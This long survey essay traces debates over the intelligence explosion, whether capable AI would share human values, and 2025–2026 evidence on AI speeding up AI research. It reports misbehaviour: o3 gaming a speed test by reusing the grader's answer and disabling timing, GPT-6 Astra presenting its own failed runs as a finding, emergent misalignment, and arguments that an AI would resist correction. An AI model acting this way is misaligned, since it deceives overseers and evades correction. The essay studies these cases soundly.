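2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ if there are no defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops systems from using their abilities to build better ones, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument does not require anything to happen within weeks, since "before long" could mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Chalmers supported the second premise by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Programming is such a method, but ordinary reproduction is not, because parents can't produce ever more intelligent children by getting better at it.

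The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this thesis was the best target for opponents. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, so that the process fades out. Chalmers doubted this would happen, because fairly small differences between people seem to make a huge difference to what they can design. Few people, for example, invent anything comparable to the computer, which Turing helped to invent.

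He then restated the argument for readers who don't believe in a single quantity called intelligence. This version needs only a capacity, G, that amplifies itself, so that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more still. G must also correlate, at least loosely, with another capacity, H, that people care about, such as scientific ability or planning skill. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, G will explode and H will rise with it.

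Skill at designing AI systems is the obvious candidate for G. Szabo's economic argument does not count against it, because a machine that specialized in AI research would do as well as a general one, and it does not matter if intelligence is only an average of separate skills. Chalmers had replaced an argument about a word with two questions of fact, but Hanson could reasonably answer no to both. The difficulty of designing better AI might grow faster than machines' skill at it. Or G might rise without other abilities, producing a series of superb AI designers that were poor at everything else.

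Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, using the example of a society of simulated minds. If their computer becomes twice as fast, the minds and the world around them speed up together, so they notice no change, although an outsider sees twice as much happen in an hour. Faster hardware makes a mind more capable only relative to something that has not sped up, such as a human being or a chemical reaction.

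Hutter noted that intelligence may have an upper limit. On the measure he devised with Legg, no agent can score higher than AIXI, so scores can't grow without bound. An intelligence explosion would then be a rapid rise toward that limit. This does little to ease worries about risk, because the limit could be very far above the human level.

### Returns above and below one

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" places the fading sequence Chalmers described within a larger question about the return on cognitive reinvestment. Developers or machines put mental work into making larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more mental work. The return is the amount of improvement this work produces. Yudkowsky asked each side to write down its return-on-investment curves.

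Suppose the first round of work improves a system by 10 points, and each later round brings a fixed multiple of the previous round's gain.

| Each gain as a multiple of the last | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | Levels off at 20 |
| 0.9 | 65 | 99.5 | Levels off at 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | Grows steadily without limit |
| 1.1 | 159 | 11,639 | Grows ever faster without limit |

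With a return of 0.9 the system never gains more than 100 points in total, while with a return of 1.1 it gains more than 10,000 in 50 rounds. But after ten rounds the second total is only about two and a half times the first, so someone with rough measurements of the early rounds could easily mistake one process for the other.

An explosion can be slow even when the return is above one. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky cited Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last. At that rate, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, but the generations were so short that the reactor's output doubled about every two minutes. If each generation were a month of AI research, the same return would take about 96 years to double the size of the gains. A real return would also not stay constant, since the easiest improvements usually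 come first.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence partly from human evolution. Natural selection produced people from apelike ancestors without any sign that each gain in intelligence took exponentially more work than the last, so he doubted that returns on improving minds diminish steeply. This is evidence about how hard the improvements were, but it is weaker evidence about a loop in which an AI improves itself, because evolution did not get better at designing brains as the brains improved.

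Dividing one round's gains by another's, as the table does, also requires expressing both in the same unit. This again raises the question of whether there is one quantity to measure.

### Whether AI abilities rise together

Researchers have looked for a g factor in AI models by treating them like people taking a battery of tests. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analyzed more than 1,200 models from a public leaderboard and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in their scores. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and favored three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling. The models in both studies are long out of date, and many leaderboard entries are variants of a few original models, which makes their scores more alike.

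Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had a practical reason for wanting one scale. Models master benchmarks so quickly that old and new ones have often taken no tests in common. So they gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted the formula

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.1, a model ten points higher should score 73%, and a model twenty points higher should score 88%. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the fit can link models that have no test in common, much as chess ratings link players who have never met. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula assumes that a single number can describe each model's capability, so a smooth rise in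 the index can't prove that one underlying ability exists.

Separate indexes for different subjects are more informative. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these figures for two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1:

| | Overall | Software engineering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 170 (a record) |
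| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | Below 170 |

The models have different strengths, but the differences are small compared with the general rise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 on Anthropic's version of the index. The two versions of the index are not identical, but the gap of more than 30 points between generations is far larger than the three-point gap between these two models in software. Szabo's forecast about markets has done badly, since the same general-purpose models are at or near the top in both mathematics and programming.

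His argument about feedback has held up better. Epoch has tested models on its own staff's work, with human graders applying the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They did better at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow. For these tasks, no simulation or automatic check can show a system in training whether it has done well.

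The two companies' next models showed that a single score can hide large differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the ECI, but Hong reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither model reached the employee standard on any task.

Choosing different tasks can reverse the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though they considered it bad at software engineering. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, which model is "more intelligent" depends on how much weight each task gets.

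Even measures of general progress can diverge. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any training with rewards. Kaplan replied that loss doesn't measure what that later training adds. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists some figures from his reply. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 12 points lower.

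A loose correlation between abilities is enough for Chalmers's second condition, and these results mostly support one. The correlation doesn't have to come from a single ability inside the models, so Hanson's point about independent modules is not an objection to the condition. A better reason for caution is that abilities may have risen together because developers spent more on data, computing power and training for all of them at once. If an AI improved its successors mainly at AI research, their other abilities might not improve as much.

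### Measuring the loop inside a company

By 2026 people could ask about the feedback loop without mentioning intelligence, because AI had begun to do a measurable share of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking that share directly. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

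METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concludes that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

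Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make its later growth look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR relied on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't check part of the conclusion. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

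METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this would imply for the researchers themselves. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Her calculation has three steps:

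1. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If each had contributed one unit a year and only algorithms sped up, they would have to contribute three units for the total to double from two to four. Cotra allows for a speed-up in algorithms of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so the pace rises with the square root of labor. Doubling or tripling it takes four or nine times as much labor.
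3. Researchers use up the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labor. She arrives at about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra explains that this is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. It differs from hiring nine more people for every researcher, since large teams get in each other's way.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration is due to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers became faster would have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In the formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labor alone raises the pace by 46%, doubling compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. He calculates that AI's share falls below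 half when the extra compute is counted.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links, which take the place of "intelligence" in Good's argument, and says how much METR's findings changed his mind about each.

| Link | Davidson's view after METR's findings |
|---|---|
| Better models supply more research labor | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labor means more total research effort, even with the same compute | Stronger than he had thought, though a shortage of compute could still slow things later |
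| More research effort produces better models | A little stronger than he had thought |

The middle link is Szabo's remark about having to run a program to find out what it will do. AI can write code for a thousand experiments, but running them still takes chips. Davidson thinks the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims about this bottleneck, because labor growth sped up while compute growth did not. If Tadepalli is right that growth in compute for experiments sped up too, the doubling is weaker evidence against those claims.

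### How fast, and how local

METR's findings count against anyone who thought that AI could not speed up AI research until it matched people at everything. The models that sped up Anthropic's work were still failing Epoch's tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

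A single doubling of the pace does not show that the return on reinvestment is above one. To show that, observers would need to see each gain produce a larger one several times, while other inputs kept to their old trends. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson regards the findings as moderate evidence for an explosion and says it "could go either way". He also argues that whether an explosion happens matters less than it seems, because full automation of AI research would make progress two or three times faster even without one, and he doesn't think people could handle that.

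Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that works the same way. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR and Anthropic can disagree about when the threshold was crossed without disagreeing about what intelligence is.

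On locality, the public record still favors Hanson. Anthropic is a large company, not the small project he described, and its acceleration took about a year. In Lee's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were within two points of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, one above it and one below. But public rankings include only released models. Mowshowitz points out that, from those alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's models jumped once and then kept improving at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. If one company began to pull far ahead, outsiders might not be able to tell from the rankings.

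## Whether an intelligent machine would share or respect human values

A feedback loop that makes machines ever more capable is dangerous only if the machines end up doing things people don't want. In the standard example, an AI's makers ask it for paperclips and it turns the whole world into them. Critics kept objecting that a machine that did this would be stupid, so a superintelligence would not do it.

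The objection runs together three claims:

1. Intelligence includes wisdom by definition, so nothing with such a foolish aim counts as intelligent.
2. An intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant.
3. A machine that understood what they meant would do it.

The claim about wisdom is mostly about the meaning of "intelligent." A critic can refuse to call the paperclip maker intelligent, but it would still be just as good at making paperclips. The claims about understanding and compliance are factual, and a machine could understand human values without following them, just as a con artist understands very well what his victims want. People in the archived debates often argued that a machine would follow human values by giving reasons to expect that it would understand them.

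### Smiling faces, June 2006

In a 2001 journal article, Hibbard proposed giving machines emotions instead of laws. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines learned into more powerful ones as innate values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky thought this would kill everyone, and in May 2003 he called the design "invariably fatal" and said he would prohibit it if he were inclined to pass regulations. Hibbard (2003) answered that prohibiting reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence".

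Yudkowsky and Hibbard resumed the argument in June 2006, when Yudkowsky asked for comments on two draft book chapters. In one of them, he quoted Hibbard's proposal and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The exchange lasted ten days and went to four mailing lists: SL4, the AGI list, the successor to the Extropians list, and a list for transhumanists.

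On 5 June Hibbard objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than any person, and that smiley-faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page he put up for readers of the chapter, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face.

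Yudkowsky replied on 6 June that people judge how stupid something is by how far it departs from what they wanted. He used an often-told, possibly apocryphal story about the US Army, in which researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The tank photographs happen to come from cloudy days, so the network learns to detect clouds. A network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same pictures. He also argued that a smarter machine would not read through its instructions and return the faulty ones, because "The AI *is* the code."

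He also explained why the fault might not show up in training. A young AI can't fill the galaxy with smiley-faces, so its trainers never get the chance to teach it that these don't count as smiles. Once it can, a vast number of tiny smiling faces will outweigh the trainers' frowns.

Hibbard then asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky said friendliness, and on 12 June he gave an example. An AI learns from a first set of labeled pictures and later, as a superintelligence, encounters a second set that includes things it has never seen. At least two rules fit all of the first set.

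| Item | In the first set? | If it learned "human smiles" | If it learned "anything that looks like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | Yes, labeled good | Good | Good |
| Dogs, cats and boats | Yes, labeled bad | Bad | Bad |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | No | Bad | Bad |
| Tiny smiley-faces | No | Bad | Good |

Any competent system can tell a picture of a smiley-face from one of a human smile, but nothing in the pictures determines which of them belong together. That depends on the rule the AI learned from its training pictures, and more computing power does not change which rule its trainers intended.

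Part of this dispute was over the word "recognize", and they settled that part. Yudkowsky thought the word implied that the right category was already in the data, and suggested "classify in the same way humans do" instead. Hibbard agreed on 15 June that this was better. He then made the factual claim that people largely agree about what is human and what is happy, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. Yudkowsky had already argued that this only moved the problem, because a machine rewarded for human agreement might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

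Hibbard and his opponent had identified their central disagreement, which was whether a system trained on approval would come to aim at what people approve of, or at something that merely coincided with approval during training. But Hibbard wrote that they disagreed about whether reinforcement learning is adequate for intelligence. He assumed that it is, and concluded that a superintelligence built on it would classify things roughly as people do. That conclusion does not follow, because he defined reinforcement learning so broadly that it included evolution, which has no human categories.

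Yudkowsky did not help much either. Hibbard had offered him a design that was harder to criticize, a machine that reads emotions as well as any person, keeps relearning how to do so, counts death as maximal unhappiness and gives extra weight to the unhappy. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic but didn't explain how it would fail. He wrote that models of intelligence are very difficult to explain and that he needed to move on. Hibbard had given up hard-wired values by 2004, before the thread began, and nothing in the thread changed either man's forecast. Two years after the exchange, Yudkowsky retold the story on his blog as a cautionary tale, in *Magical Categories*.

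### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) gave the reply to the objection its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal (what an agent wants for its own sake). For example, a superintelligence could aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

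Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", a definition that leaves out wisdom. He illustrated this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no side on that, but observed that the man might still be an excellent planner. He defended his definition by arguing that people need to know how well a system plans in order to predict what it will do, whether or not they would call its behavior rational or moral.

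Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them will be moved to act on them. Rewording can't remove the disagreement over this part of the claim about wisdom, because "ought" is among the basic words that Chalmers exempted from his test. Defenders of the view compare the paperclip maker to a brilliant reasoner who denies evolution. Such a person is easy to imagine, but one would still expect a machine that reasons well about everything to work out that evolution is true, and perhaps also that paperclips don't matter.

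Bostrom's first answer came from David Hume, who held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. He added that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override its moral knowledge, or might be extremely intelligent without forming the relevant beliefs. It might even have a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. These answers show only that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, not that one is likely.

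Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong likewise defended a narrow version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first argued that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, using Hutter's AIXI as one theoretical example. In a draft posted on LessWrong, Armstrong described his target as the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". He said he would consider the paper a success if it forced people who believed this to argue for it.

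*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the thesis's name because many readers with a background in statistics take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, the thesis would concern the machines people will actually build and would imply that their goals are very unlikely to be good. Logic alone cannot show that a possible outcome is probable. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry by supporters of the thesis, does make a claim about practice. It says the thesis is meant to be true of the world and not "true-by-definition because of how we sneakily defined 'optimization problem'".

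Bostrom paired orthogonality with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things because those things are useful for almost any goal. These include survival and keeping one's current goals. An agent that stops wanting paperclips, for example, will make fewer of them. An AI with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and the better it understood its makers' objections, the better it could anticipate the correction. Bostrom noted exceptions to this thesis too, such as that an agent might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner.

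### "Assuming the conclusion", 2012

Definitions of this kind made some LessWrong readers suspicious. In 2012 a commenter called ciphergoth suggested "really powerful optimization process" as a name with fewer muddled connotations than "AI". Another commenter replied, "Assuming the conclusion," and compared the suggestion to renaming the Moon the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball" during an argument about whether it is made of Gouda. A third commenter had started to speak of optimizers because much of what they had wanted to say about intelligences seemed to be true of optimizers in general, including ones that nobody would call intelligent.

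A user named Dmytry then told the third commenter that "optimizer" suggested a particular, unworkable design. His example was a program that improves an airplane wing by running a simulator over and over. He thought people see this work and imagine a similar program optimizing wings in the real world. But the real-world program would need a model of the world and some way of connecting the model to the things it represents.

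The other commenter asked what he would call something that changes its surroundings to get closer to a result fixed in advance. Dmytry answered that they might as well call it "scary AI" and agree that scary AI is scary by definition. He argued that nothing people normally call intelligent fits the description. Evolution has no predetermined result, ancient Egyptians could not have named a result that humanity was working toward, and programs that design circuits or wings don't act on their surroundings. In his view, only the AI in the warnings and its friendly counterpart fit.

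The other commenter was bewildered because they had never offered a definition of intelligence. They tried starting again from observation, asking what someone could observe about an unknown X that would be evidence of intelligence. X might be mold in a refrigerator, a neighbor's child, a pile of rocks or a computer program.

Dmytry said that intelligence is the ability to solve problems by choosing a course of action from a huge number of possibilities. He considered large effects a poor sign of intelligence, because a thermostat with a powerful heater also has them. He said an AI might want to leave the world much as it would have been without the AI, and then a smarter version would change less than a dumber one. The other commenter summarized this and asked whether the summary was right. Dmytry replied with remarks about the positive connotations of "optimal" and about a brick that contains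 a whole simulated society. He added that anyone who talks only about processes acting on the real world leaves out all the harmless goals an AI could have.

The other commenter agreed with several of these points but was "completely at a loss" about how the points answered the question, and said they would leave the conversation. Dmytry then explained that he had distrusted the summary because people almost always summarize to twist one another's words. He wrote that arguments over definitions are usually a technique for steering toward a conclusion chosen in advance. The other commenter said they usually restated an opponent's view to check that they had understood it. They were now irritated at being treated as malicious, and withdrew for good.

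Dmytry was wrong about the logic. Naming a kind of machine doesn't imply that anyone will build one, and the description he objected to doesn't specify whether the result is good or bad. It fits a person building a house and, loosely, Dmytry's own thermostat. His opponent had said more than once that the class included things that aren't scary.

Dmytry was right that the phrase isn't neutral, because anyone who agrees that AGI will be a process that changes its environment to reach a fixed result has already conceded much of the argument about risk. He expected instead that machines would solve problems inside their own models and have no aims for the outside world. Asking what developers would build might have drawn out this prediction, but the other commenter asked what would count as evidence of intelligence, so they kept arguing about labels.

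By 2026 developers were selling agents that edit files, run experiments and operate other software until they finish a task, so machines that act on their surroundings to reach a result are no longer "purely theoretical", as Dmytry called them. His prediction has held up better on the fixed, predetermined goal, because these agents get a new task with each request and their developers have not built a single aim for the whole world into any of them.

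### The genie and the nanny

Loosemore, whose circularity challenge Wang had answered in 2007, pressed the objection hardest. He argued that an AI too confused to distinguish maximizing human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be just as confused about which end of a weapon to point at people. Such an AI would never have become powerful, he said, and dumb AIs are "not an existential threat".

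Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, replied in a 2013 essay whose title became a slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He fully accepted that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant better than they did. But he argued that its goals would come from the much simpler program they started with, the "seed". They would have to write the seed before any machine understood human values, and while they understood those values imperfectly themselves. They couldn't ask the superintelligence how to write it, because the superintelligence wouldn't exist yet.

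Bensinger argued that telling the seed to adopt better values once it is smart enough to know what they are does not avoid this problem, because that instruction also has to be code. The programmers would have to specify what counts as better values, and any mistake would persist as the machine improved itself. He added that a machine needs only to be good at programming to start an intelligence explosion, and that good programmers are not always good moral philosophers. A machine that reasons badly also gets constant feedback from its failures, but it is hard to set up anything that corrects wrong answers to ethical dilemmas.

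Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, responded that such a machine would be incoherent. Most people would question the sanity of anyone who proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring people's brains to enjoy sitting in jars, yet MIRI called a machine with the same plan superintelligent. He blamed an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Under this doctrine, the imagined AI knows that its knowledge is incomplete, its concepts are vague and its reasoning can go wrong, but when its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is such an error, it still acts as if its conclusion were certain.

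Loosemore thought only one type of design would do this, a logical AI with explicit goal statements and a number to maximize. He contrasted it with "swarm relaxation", in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. The same process would govern the system's motives, so no single badly worded goal could dominate. He noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical type, whereas about seven billion humans were examples of the other type. He accused Legg and Hutter of trying to "legislate away" the ordinary meaning of intelligence so that a machine that contradicted itself could still qualify.

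A reply on LessWrong, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, denied that Yudkowsky's argument required the doctrine. It argued that the AI would listen to the protests, update its beliefs and understand that its programmers now regarded the goal as a mistake, but would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted. Another commenter suggested that Loosemore was really describing "goal infallibility", meaning that the AI could doubt every belief it held but could not conclude that it was wrong about its goal.

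That suggestion removes most of the verbal confusion. Loosemore's contradiction exists only if a goal is a kind of belief, which facts can disprove. A machine that maximizes a number has no such belief to correct and can be consistent. Loosemore's expectation would hold for a machine that treats its instructions as evidence of what people want. Which kind people would build was a factual question about design, and he deserves credit for raising it. But in the paper he predicted that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction and make itself safe. In the version he posted on LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he said only that it would "(probably)" become safer.

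Loosemore was largely right about the design. Language models store what they have learned in billions of numbers that work together, and no line of code specifies a goal. They are much closer to his swarm than to his logical AI, so their behavior is evidence about whether such a design is enough to make a system do what people mean.

### Did language models refute the fears?

In 2023 language models began to look like evidence against Bensinger's side. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) distinguished specifying human values from understanding them and from caring about them. Specifying values means producing something that programmers can consult and that rates outcomes about as an ordinary person would. An AI might understand values without helping with this, since it could lie or stay silent.

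Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he argued that its staff had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to get an AI to care about them. His evidence included a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the cartoon a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out things he cared about. By 2023, GPT-4 could sensibly judge outcomes that people described to it. Barnett concluded that specification had turned out easier than MIRI expected, and that its staff should be somewhat more optimistic.

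Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, an improvement that leaves the main problem unsolved. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

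Other commenters made more progress. One replied that programmers could already have told an AI to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good. That instruction is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Someone countered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system and evaluate each decision as it comes up. Another commenter argued that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the bad ones. Better understanding alone therefore doesn't ensure that good goals become easier to reach relative to bad ones, which is what matters.

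Some of the dispute was over what "human values" meant. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while several MIRI writers meant what people would want after far more knowledge and reflection, which GPT-4 could not report. But the dispute also involved a failed forecast. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky answered, "Well said." Barnett quotes Bensinger's later admission that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would be so good at language before it could match people at science in general.

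That mistake matters for the argument about the seed. Developers had systems that understood ordinary instructions years before anything like a superintelligence, and could use them to train and test later ones. Bensinger had assumed that programmers would have to write the goals before any machine understood them, so Barnett was right that one expected obstacle had shrunk. His evidence on compliance was weaker. He wrote that GPT-4 "literally executes your intended instructions in practice", but GPT-4 mostly answered questions, and a system that carries out long tasks has many more chances to depart from what the user intended.

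### Models that understand and cheat anyway

METR tested this more directly in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks, probably in part because it could read the scoring code in the research tasks. In one run, o3 was asked to make a program faster. It instead found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it as its own, and disabled part of the timing.

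METR then asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behavior fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Ignorance of what people wanted therefore doesn't explain o3's behavior, as it might for older examples of reward hacking, such as a boat-racing AI that went in circles collecting points. Its answers don't prove that it was thinking about the user's wishes while it cheated, but they do show that it had this knowledge and that having it didn't prevent the cheating.

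This is a very small-scale case of the combination that Hibbard and Loosemore had called contradictory. It also resembles Yudkowsky's smiling faces example, because high scores and good work usually go together during training, and a model can learn to pursue the scores. Dmytry's airplane wing is also relevant, because o3 improved a measurement and left the real program as slow as before. But o3 did so by interfering with the computer it was running on, which Dmytry had not expected such programs to do.

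### Values that travel together

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be true even if every machine anyone built turned out kind. The practical question is which values training tends to produce, and the evidence on this does not fit the idea that programmers can set a machine's goal independently of everything else.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers used similar flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class.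 The model had apparently learned not only how to write bad code but also something about the kind of assistant that would sabotage a user.

Good behavior can spread in a similar way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

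Loosemore could claim some support from both experiments. Values in these systems depend on a lot of context, and a model that learns one good habit may learn others. But the same mechanism produced general malice from training on a few thousand pieces of bad code, so a swarm of weak constraints can settle on the wrong values as well as the right ones. Hibbard's hope that machines could learn a human consensus about what is good also looks more reasonable than it did in 2006.

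The result of the direct training supports Yudkowsky's view. Models trained on cases like those in the test gave the right answers there but behaved no better elsewhere, much as the AI in his example could label every picture in the first set correctly and still have learned the wrong rule. Anthropic could detect this because it had separate audits to compare. Yudkowsky's harder case was a machine that gains abilities its trainers could not have included in either the training or the audit.

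## Human-level intelligence and "real" understanding as thresholds

The machines in these warnings did not exist yet, so people wanted to know when they would. To give a date, forecasters had to name an event, and they usually chose the arrival of "human-level" intelligence. This was a natural choice because the argument for an intelligence explosion begins with a machine as good as its makers at AI research. Some critics preferred a different threshold, "real" understanding, which they thought no program would ever reach.

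### Why experts refused to give a date

Several well-qualified people declined to say when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser quoted three of them in a 2013 piece for MIRI. Pat Hayes, a past president of AAAI, a leading professional society for AI researchers, said nobody could answer the question, because he did not accept the notion of human-level AI "as meaningful". William Uther replied, "I do not think this term is well defined," and Alan Bundy did not think the concept was "well formed".

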